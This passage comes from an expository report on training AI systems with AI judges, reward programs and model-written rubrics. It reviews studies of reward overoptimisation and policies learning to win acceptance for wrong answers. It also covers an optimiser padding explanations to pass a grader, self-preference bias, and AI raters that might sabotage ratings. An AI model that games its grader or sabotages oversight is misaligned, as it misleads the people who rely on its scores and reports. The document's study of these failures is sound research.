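Human value peaks at about 1.36 with 17 drafts, then falls until the winner is no better than a draft chosen at random, while the judge's score keeps rising. This happens because a draft with the quotation almost always wins if the candidates include one, and 100 drafts have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. With thousands of drafts, human value recovers somewhat, because the judge has many drafts with the quotation to choose from and picks the best written. Even so, the winner has a feature that nobody wanted, and its human value is more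 than two points below that of the best draft.

People's dislike of the quotation makes this case worse, but the case would differ from the harmless one even without it. If people were indifferent to the quotation, human value would still fall from a peak of about 1.55 to 0.88 with 300 drafts. A normally distributed quirk with standard deviation 0.5 could be perfectly negatively correlated with human value and still not change which draft wins, because the judge's score would be h − 0.5h = 0.5h, which puts the drafts in the same order.

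The outcome depends on how the quirk is assumed to be distributed. In the harmless case, a quirk of 5 points would be ten standard deviations from the mean, so selection almost never finds one. In the harmful case, one draft in a hundred has a quirk that large. A judge's average error and agreement rate are poor guides to this difference. The judge that agrees on 98.5% of pairs is much more dangerous than the other judge once selection becomes intense.

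### Overoptimisation in real reward models

Overoptimisation means training so hard on an imperfect reward that performance on the true goal gets worse while the reward rises. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 with GPT-3 models. As in the later experiment by Aouad and colleagues, a large reward model stood in for the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs without noise, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the large model's score as the true reward, which rose at first and later fell.

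They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. For best-of-n selection, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 drafts and 3.6 for 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

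where α describes the initial gain and β the later damage. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) in the first case and at d = exp(α/β − 1) in the second. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more data both reduced the damage. A bigger policy didn't overoptimise more than a smaller one, although they compared only two sizes. Many developers add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better result for a given distance, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings. Stopping early helps if the developer knows where the true reward peaks, but finding that point requires measuring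 the true reward, because the reward used in training keeps rising past it.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will then write answers longer than anyone wants. The labels in this experiment matched the "human" preferences, so all the damage came from the reward model's mistakes in generalising. A judge's quirk would add to this damage, and Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

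New labels help with only one of these problems. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers collect new labels k times during training, the final true reward should rise by βd log k, under some simplifying assumptions. The calculation assumes the labels reflect the true goal. New labels from the same AI judge would correct the reward model's errors in predicting the judge, but they would not correct the judge's own quirks.

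Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. A length correction changed the trade-off but did not relieve overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. The study used GPT-4's preferences as the standard of true quality, and GPT-4 has the length bias described earlier. Saito and colleagues found that it almost always chose the longer of two creative answers if their lengths differed enough. A quirk like this is hard to see among answers of similar length and grows as the policy moves towards longer ones.

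### What people thought of a policy trained on AI labels

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used real human evaluators instead of a stand-in, and a real AI judge as the labeller. The judge, gpt-3.5-turbo (since replaced by newer models), compared answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. This cost about ¥0.32 per prompt, against roughly ¥150 for human labels. They trained a reward model on the AI labels, then used it to train a 13-billion-parameter policy. About 20 human evaluators compared the policy's answers to 240 prompts with those of the model before this training, without knowing which model wrote which. They also marked each answer separately as satisfactory or not.

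In the middle of training, people preferred the new policy's answers 58.13% of the time. But the share of satisfactory answers had fallen from 62.92% to 58.33%, and it fell to 54.58% by the end of training. Li and colleagues examined individual cases and found that the wins came mainly from style. Answers that were already acceptable had become longer and more detailed, and the extra detail introduced errors. In one example, the policy added an explanation to a line of classical poetry and got the poem wrong.

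The labels explain how this could happen. The AI judge agreed with people on 78% of sampled pairs for open questions, but only 48% for multiple-choice questions, which is about chance. According to Li and colleagues, it tended to favour detailed and attractively written answers even when it should have been judging correctness. If the labels carry almost no information about correctness, the reward is determined by the judge's consistent preference for a certain style.

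The fall from 62.92% to 58.33% is a difference of 11 answers out of 240, which could be partly chance. But the average score on four standard benchmarks also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while the reward kept rising. The policy clearly picked up the judge's preference for style. The study did not compare how strong that preference was in the judge and in the policy, so it is unknown whether training made it stronger.

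Li and colleagues then gave the judge the correct answers to the maths and multiple-choice questions, which raised label accuracy to at least 80% on both. A policy trained on the improved labels, along with some extra examples of harmful requests, still won 56.87% of comparisons, and its share of satisfactory answers rose to 65%. The first policy did slightly better on the usual test, which asks people which answer they prefer.

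### Wrong answers that a judge accepts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives clearer evidence that training can enlarge a judge's weakness. In its self-play experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and then trained on its verdicts. The judge never saw the correct answers, but Zhou used them to track true accuracy.

Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then tested the original judge on wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Because the judge was the same in both tests, the policy had learned to produce the kinds of mistake that this judge accepts. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average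 and neatly laid out, but contained faulty arithmetic.

In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, so the training method itself is unlikely to have caused the gap to grow when accepted answers were rewarded.

Using other judges did not solve the problem. Zhou showed the answers to judges from two other model families, Llama and Gemma, and both accepted more of the wrong answers after training than before. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three. Training directly on the panel's verdict was even worse. The share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted wrong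 answers more often. The three judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, and the policy moved towards the ones that all three accepted.

The size of the gap depends on how many wrong answers there are to exploit. If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

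Since f is at most 1, the gap is at most 1 − a. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the main test by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it got 76% to 88% of the problems right, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. The 74-point gap therefore applies to tasks that a policy can barely do, which are also the tasks people most want an AI's help judging.

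The effect does not appear in every run, either. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model as both policy and judge. In three runs the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points without a significant change in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. Whether the policy learns to exploit the weakness in a given run seems to depend on chance.

Selection alone can produce the same pattern, as in the draft-report calculation. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then had the same model judge them and choose one. With only one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the true pass rate. With the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

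Developers can also optimise a prompt against a judge without training any model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of another that reviewed contracts. An AI judge scored the reviewer's explanations and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The rewriting model started wrapping every explanation in a paragraph full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer's precision in finding defects did not improve. This is one engineer's account of his own system, based on small test sets and single runs, but it shows an optimiser finding a judge's preference without being told about it.

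### How a rewarded habit spreads

A quirk can also outlast the reward that produced it if developers train later models on the outputs of earlier ones. The best-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response as it was elsewhere.

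Part of the difference comes from the personality's instructions, which called for playful language. OpenAI traced the rest to a reward that was meant to encourage the Nerdy style but unintentionally favored creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored outputs with creature words higher than outputs for the same task without them.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI suggests a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of these contain creature words, the model produces such words more often, and developers then use its outputs as examples for further training. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and a search through its training examples turned up many mentions of goblins and gremlins.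 The model mentioned creatures more often than its predecessor, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it.

The quirk clearly grew, since a preference within one reward became a noticeable habit across several generations of models. It is unclear from the account whether the scores came from an AI judge, a reward model trained on human choices or something else, so the case is evidence about quirks in rewards generally. Fortunately, mentions of goblins are easy to spot and count, but a slight preference for confident cost estimates could spread in the same way without any employee noticing.

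Training on model-generated data can also distort the tests that should catch such habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judge models that are related to the model that wrote the training examples. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. Judges favoured policies trained on data from related models, a bias the paper describes as harder to detect than previously known ones. For the consultancy, a policy trained on one model's reports could therefore appear to improve just because a related model is grading it.

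### Can a policy become better than its supervisor?

A policy does not have to inherit every fault of the model that supervises it. When a model trained on a less capable model's labels performs better than those labels, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation. The division into value, quirk and noise shows when to expect this. If the supervisor's mistakes are random, no rule predicts them, so the policy can learn only the preference behind the correct labels, and with enough data it will match people more often than the supervisor does. But mistakes that come from a quirk follow a rule, which the policy can learn along with the preference.

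The experiment with 33.6% contradictory labels fits the favourable half of this picture, because the reward models kept improving with more data. The harmlessness result from Google's comparison of AI and human feedback also fits, because the policy trained on AI labels did better than the one trained on human labels. Li and colleagues report a smaller example. Their AI judge agreed with people on only 56% of pairs of mathematical answers, but the policy trained on its labels improved somewhat on a standard mathematics test. This is weak evidence, because the policy got worse at other things during the same training, and a policy trained on much more accurate mathematical labels did not improve on that test.

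A more capable policy may already be good enough at the task to ignore a supervisor's mistakes, or it may be good enough at modeling the supervisor to predict them. Which happens depends partly on what the training rewards. If the policy gets its reward for matching the supervisor's verdicts as closely as possible, learning the quirk increases that reward.

Developers can also try to make the supervisor's errors harder to exploit. In Zhou's experiments, the judge that accepted so many wrong answers could solve 93% of the problems itself, but seeing a finished answer misled it. Asking it to recompute the solution helped little, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. In further runs, Zhou used a stricter version as the reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. It accepted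 none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in an audit, and the gap did not open up. Accuracy stayed about the same, because the policy did not learn any new mathematics from the more accurate reward.

Having the judge commit to its own solution first requires a judge that can do the task and a task with a single answer that a program can compare. A report on a flood barrier has no such answer. On the coding problems, this method reduced the gap for every judge Zhou tried except the smallest. The smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and its gap widened from 59 to 64 points.

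## What if the AI writes the reward code or the grading criteria?

When a task has no single correct answer, a judge can't work one out before seeing the outputs. But a developer can still set the standard in advance by having the assisting model write a program that computes the reward or a rubric that a grader applies. People can then read and correct it.

### From a description to a reward program

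Reward programs suit tasks where software can observe what the system does, as in robotics and games. Eureka and Text2Reward, both from 2023, were early systems in which a language model turned a plain description of a task into reward code. Eureka also trained agents on the code, scored their behaviour with a separate measure of success, and had the model revise the code based on the scores. This loop only works if there is already a way to measure success.

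*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the model has no such measure while it writes. In one simulation, a household robot has to carry apples and eggs from a table to a sink. The instructions are also to alternate between apples and eggs, and to keep away from a stool when fetching or carrying an egg. The language model, GPT-4o, receives these instructions and the part of the simulator's code that shows what a reward program can observe. It writes eight candidate programs, and software discards any that contain errors or refer to things the simulator doesn't report. An agent then trains on each remaining program, combined with the ordinary reward for finishing the task, and the system keeps the programs whose agents finish the task.

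These checks catch broken code and rewards so badly balanced that the agent abandons the task, but they do not test whether the agent keeps away from the stool.

The study compared two forms of reward program. A flat program scores each action using only the current state of the room. A hierarchical program scores the choice of the next subtask separately from how the agent carries it out, so it can take into account what the agent is trying to do. The flat programs could not directly detect whether the agent was on its way to an egg, and they applied the stool penalty only when the agent picked something up or put it down. On a hand-written score for the requested behaviour, agents trained on these programs averaged −35.2, worse than the −23.4 of agents given no instruction about the stool. Agents trained on hierarchical programs averaged −3.8. Someone skimming a flat program would have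 seen a stool penalty and might have approved the program.

Hierarchical programs did better than flat ones but still often fell short. In a simulated rescue mission, 69% of the hierarchical programs that passed the checks produced agents with the highest possible score for the task and the requested behaviour together, compared with 12.5% of the flat programs that passed. In the household task, the figures were 62.5% and zero.

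Qian and colleagues also had 30 people watch videos of the agents and rate from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the written instructions. Half watched the rescue mission and half watched a salad-making task. In the rescue mission, the hierarchical agents averaged 4.64 overall and the flat ones 3.46. For chopping vegetables in the requested order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. People can therefore recognise the behaviour they asked for in agents trained on model-written rewards, at least when the instructions are precise. But all the agents shown had already finished the task, and both groups had model-written rewards, so the ratings don't show whether a human programmer would have done better.

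A human programmer might well have done worse. In *On Specification Data*, a 2025 conference talk, Booth presented evidence that experts are bad at writing reward functions even in a trivial setting. Their rewards suited the training algorithm the expert had in mind but could fail with another, and often did not express what the expert intended. A faulty reward program is therefore not by itself evidence of an AI's quirk. However, an expert knows what she meant and may recognise the mistake when she watches the agent. Qian and colleagues' system does not compare the agent's behaviour with the instructions before returning the finished programs.

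### A rubric for every prompt

Software can't observe whether a medical answer or a flood-barrier report is good, so developers use rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. The model saw the question and a reference answer, and wrote about seven criteria on average, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini graded them against the rubric, and its scores served as the reward.

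In the simpler version, the grader decides separately whether an answer y to question x meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided.

One of their published examples shows how much the model can add. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. The reference answer is a single sentence that correctly picks ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, and only one checks that choice. Others come from the wording of the question, but an optional one gives credit for additional examples or explanation, which neither the question nor the reference answer requires. With the weights above, the seven criteria add up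 to 5.3. An answer that picks the wrong solvent but meets the other six scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The reference answer itself meets the criterion for the right solvent and avoids the one pitfall, so it scores 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. It deserves to lose some points because the question asks for reasons, but few chemists would rank it below an answer that picks the wrong solvent.

In the other version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did better overall, and it avoids fixed weights like those in the boric acid example. But the grader uses its own discretion to combine its separate findings into that score, and nobody can read how it does so.

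Developers have since used rubrics more widely. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that adds them to mathematics training, where they can penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues use subject-matter experts to guide the criteria. Many pipelines have neither an expert nor a reference answer. In a baseline procedure described in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge sees only the user's request. It identifies the type of task, outlines what a strong answer would cover, and turns the outline into four to seven criteria. Because the outline is the judge's own idea of a good answer, the criteria reflect the judge's preferences.

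### How a vague request gets filled in

Suppose the consultancy asks an assisting model to "reward reports that are well supported, not too long, and clear about what the council should do". The model writes a scoring program and leaves one item to a grader.

| What the model writes | Default it introduces | Would a careful reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 point for each page over 40 | "Not too long" means 40 pages | Yes, and the consultancy can change the number to 60 |
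| Add 1 point per source, up to 30 | "Well supported" means many sources | Probably, if the reader wonders whether ten strong sources should lose to thirty weak ones |
| Count sources by counting citations | Thirty citations of one source earn full marks | Only by studying the code or testing it on such a report |
| Add 10 points if the grader finds that the report "makes a clear recommendation" | The grader's idea of "clear", which might exclude "build it only if the state pays half" | No, because the wording matches the request |
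| Nothing about upkeep | The cost of maintaining the barrier doesn't matter | Only if the reader already has upkeep in mind |

The consultancy's own engineer would also have had to choose a page limit, and she might have made the same mistake in counting sources. But she would have filled the gaps in the request using her knowledge of the council, which the model lacked. If other customers send the same model similarly vague requests, many may get the same 40-page limit.

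### Do model-written rubrics match human ones?

Gunjal and colleagues compared the two in training using HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They trained the same small policy on about 3,500 of these conversations with different rewards, then tested it on 1,000 others using the physicians' criteria.

| Reward during training | Test score |
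|---|---|
| Grader's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

When the model had a reference answer to work from, its rubrics were as useful as the human ones. The one-point advantage means little, since another run in the same paper with apparently similar rubrics scored 37.2%. Without a reference answer, scores varied somewhat with the model that wrote the rubric, from 31.1% to 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics scored highest and came close to the human ones.

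Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger gap. They chose 1,147 difficult pairs of answers with known human preferences. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Annotators wrote rubrics of yes-or-no criteria from the instructions, without seeing the answers. AI judges then picked the better answer in each pair. GPT-5.1 was right on 51.5% of pairs with no rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it had written itself and 82.9% with the human rubric. For Gemini-3-Pro, the figures were 57.3%, 60.4% and 82.5%. Across seven judges, switching from the judge's own rubric to the human one raised accuracy by between 22 and 28 percentage points.

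Accuracy stayed about the same when the model sampled more criteria or revised them repeatedly, so this gap remained. Gemini-3-Flash did much better with just two human criteria chosen at random (75.4%) than with a full rubric of its own (58.0%).

Zhang and colleagues also matched the model-written criteria against the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched no human one. They call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which may be too harsh, since some could be sensible requirements that the annotators left out. Others were clearly harmful. One user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric allowed an assumed rate and checked the arithmetic, so the judge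 preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked. A model-written rubric for a programming request required particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned.

*RubricRAG* (2026) similarly reports that, in medicine, generated rubrics may capture the general intent of human-written ones but miss their detailed clinical criteria. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions made its rubrics closer to human ones in wording, but not necessarily in meaning.

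The two main results can both be right because the studies measured different things. Gunjal and colleagues measured average improvement over a fairly short training run, where most differences between answers are probably ordinary ones that either kind of rubric would detect. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which a poor answer looks good, and such answers become more common as a policy learns what earns reward. Their result therefore seems the better guide to strong optimisation, although they didn't train any policies on the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in both training and the main evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses could have kept some of that advantage there. This can't explain all the gains from rubrics, because the trained policies also improved on a multiple-choice science test that doesn't depend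 on a grader's opinion.

### The grader adds its own errors

A good rubric still needs a grader to apply it correctly. Even with human-written criteria, the judges in RubricBench got at least one in seven pairs of answers wrong. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Another found that both answers met every criterion and broke the tie with a criterion of its own.

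Self-preference can also persist when models grade with rubrics. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as both writers and graders. They measured how often each grader passed an output on criteria it had actually failed. They then divided each grader's false-pass rate on its own outputs by its rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

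On programming problems, where each criterion was a test that the code passed or failed, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader on these problems, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1, and only two were clearly above 1.

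On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers almost 5 points out of 100 too high, relative to how it scored other models. The smallest Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while the two Llama models graded their own answers less leniently than those of unrelated models. The standard was the majority verdict of five AI judges, so a preference shared by all five might not show up in these figures.

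Self-preference was much weaker with rubrics than when a judge chose between two answers. A panel of judges from five model families reduced it further but did not remove it. Pombal and colleagues did not train a policy on these verdicts. In training, all the outputs would come from one policy, so a judge that was equally lenient towards all of that policy's failures would not favour any particular kind of answer. But on HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. If the same happened in training, a policy graded by itself or a closely related model would face less pressure to improve its emergency referrals than its accuracy.

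### What people can fix by reading and editing

Written criteria do have advantages. Developers can inspect and change them without collecting new labels, as with the principles in *Constitutional AI*. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics helped judges of every size prefer doctor-approved answers to deliberately worsened ones, and helped small judges most.

The most obvious limit on human checking is the amount of text. A reward program may be a page long, but the medical dataset from Gunjal and colleagues contains 154,808 criteria. Reading each one once, at ten seconds apiece, would take 430 hours, so a mistake in any one of them can easily go unnoticed. The dataset's pitfall criteria are supposed to describe good behaviour, so that an answer earns points by meeting them. But in a sample rubric about treating a dangerous acid build-up in the blood, one begins "Does not mention the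 risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Taken literally, it rewards an answer for omitting a safety warning, an error that a doctor reading the rubric would spot quickly.

Editing the visible parts of the grading criteria may also have less effect than expected. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional, the policy's score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing all the pitfall criteria made no difference. The researchers suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard for a model to write because it must anticipate the policy's mistakes.

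When a criterion is missing, like the one about upkeep, people have no line to correct. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a rubric omits an essential criterion and a factual error goes unchecked. People are more likely to notice such a gap when they see an output that exploits it.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool built around this idea. GPT-4 suggests criteria for a task, and the user edits, deletes or adds to them. A model then writes several possible checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions to a grader. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

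In one study, nine professionals who work with language models needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs changed their minds about the criteria. Some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift and conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they have judged outputs. This is a problem for a rubric approved before training begins, because people approve it based on outputs they have seen or can imagine, and training then produces different ones.

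People also interpret vague words differently, and editing often misses this. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) observed 15 practitioners at IBM write and revise criteria for AI judges over 131 evaluations. One task was to judge whether an invitation to an office party was inclusive. Some participants wanted the email to name many holidays, such as Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali, while others wanted it to avoid mentioning any culture. One thought inclusiveness was about money and looked for a $40 limit on gifts. All of them could have approved the criterion "the email is inclusive" with their own meaning in mind, and a grader might then apply a meaning that none of them intended.

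Participants most often responded by making their definitions more specific, which accounted for 37% of changes when the judge rated one output at a time. A more specific definition leaves the judge less room for interpretation, but only of words that someone has noticed are ambiguous, and the judge may still not follow it. One participant complained that the judge was "opinionated" and "didn't enforce my criteria". In 18% of changes, participants switched to a different judge.

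Participants also changed their own verdicts. One said the judge had applied his definition of faithfulness to a source more accurately than he had, and had helped him find gaps in his quick assessment. So if agreement rises after the criteria are edited, the criteria may now express the person's view better, or the person may have moved towards the judge's verdicts.

Looking at more outputs would help with missing criteria and vague words, but it takes up the time that the assisting model was supposed to save. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that fully aligning an AI evaluator with its user would require the user to label every output, which would defeat the purpose. As a compromise, EvalGen has users grade outputs while they wait for the model to finish writing its checks.

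## Is it enough that a human makes the final judgement?

Some people favour having a human rater make every final judgement, with the assisting model acting only as an adviser. They expect this to keep the reward based on human preferences, because nothing enters the reward until a person has agreed to it.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity*, defend keeping people involved. They expect AI raters to keep improving, but they call people "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions of human preference. They argue that human values keep changing and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. They also point out that people and AI raters have different weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one may not fool the other, and that a capable AI rater might sabotage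 the ratings.

The definitional claim is convincing that the standard comes from people, since an outcome nobody would want under any conditions doesn't match human preferences. But a rater can still misstate her own preference, especially after reading someone else's notes. When Bridgers, Jain and colleagues presented the argument in a forum post, a commenter objected that human control in the physical world is easier to manipulate than control built into the AI's own decision-making.

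### Early results with assistants and critics

The first experiments supported the use of AI advisers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) had people answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that often got them wrong. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others covered 5,000-word stories that participants had only five minutes to consult. On the exam questions, participants alone averaged 57%, the assistant alone scored at most 66%, and participants with the assistant averaged 75%. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%.

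Participants managed this by asking the assistant about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation to see whether the reply changed, and requesting quotations they could look up in the story. They still sometimes trusted it too much. On the exam questions, the group answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time.

The conditions were also favourable. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. The researchers also excluded one person from each group of five for outperforming the assistant unaided. Participants found the assistant less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent details. Judging which of two reports is better often involves such interpretation.

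An assistant can also advise by writing critiques that point out flaws in an output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries and showed raters up to eight of its critiques at a time. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writer had hidden on purpose. Raters who saw the critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters who didn't. There was little sign of extra false alarms, since the people who wrote these summaries considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted raters'.

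McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. CriticGPT caught far more deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They made fewer false reports than CriticGPT but more than contractors working unaided.

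These assistants are old by now, and people have less to add when the AI is already better at the task. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in which teams of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that complementarity, where combined human and AI judgements are more accurate than either alone, depends on people and AI making different errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), simply combining the two gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone.

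### Which kind of advice helps a fact-checker?

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of advice to raters who were deciding whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers checked the raters' decisions against labels from high-quality raters. The AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as its confidence.

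On all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. When the researchers used the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the assistant's for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%, better than either alone. People then made the final judgement on only about 15% of sentences.

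The researchers then showed different parts of the assistant's output to separate groups of raters. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided raters averaged 69.3%. The only advice that significantly improved on this was a set of search results with selected quotations, which raised accuracy to 73.3%. The effect of the main forms of advice depended on whether the assistant's own verdict was right:

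| What raters saw | Rater accuracy when the assistant was right | Rater accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, not a significant change |
| Verdict only | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
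| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw a verdict backed by reasoning or a confidence score showed overreliance, meaning they accepted the AI's suggestion when their own judgement would have been right. They did so despite warnings in several places in the interface that the information could be misleading. Raters who saw only quotations had to draw their own conclusions, and some of those quotations may have been useful even when the assistant's conclusion was wrong.

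The evidence for overreliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Showing reasoning with a verdict lowered accuracy (p < 0.001), while showing quotations raised it (p = 0.023). Nine independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value as low as 0.023 about 19% of the time by chance. In a follow-up with more raters per sentence, majority votes based on quotations raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%, but previous participants could join this round, so practice may explain some of the gain.

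Practice clearly mattered by the third round, when unaided raters averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first. Quotations no longer helped raters on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the assistant's full output significantly lowered their accuracy. A developer who has found a helpful form of advice may therefore have to retest it as raters gain experience.

### How a quirk gets through the rater

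A model from Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, helps to show how advice affects a label. In simplified notation, a rater's feedback on an output is

feedback = Σ bᵢvᵢ

where bᵢ is how strongly she believes that feature i is present and vᵢ is how much she values that feature. An assistant can change her feedback by changing her beliefs, even if her values stay the same.

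Suppose the consultancy's rater takes off 1 point for each missing citation and 3 points for each weak causal argument. Report A's only flaws are four missing citations, and Report B's are two weak causal arguments. With full information, she would score A at −4 and B at −6. Working alone, she notices half the flaws of each kind, so she scores A at −2 and B at −3. She then picks A 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula.

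Now an assistant points out every missing citation but no weak arguments. She scores A at −4 and still scores B at −3, so she picks A only 27% of the time. All the assistant's claims are true, and she knows about five of the six flaws instead of three, but her label is more likely to be wrong. If the assistant does this on every pair, the reward model will learn to give citations too much weight, even though a person chose every label.

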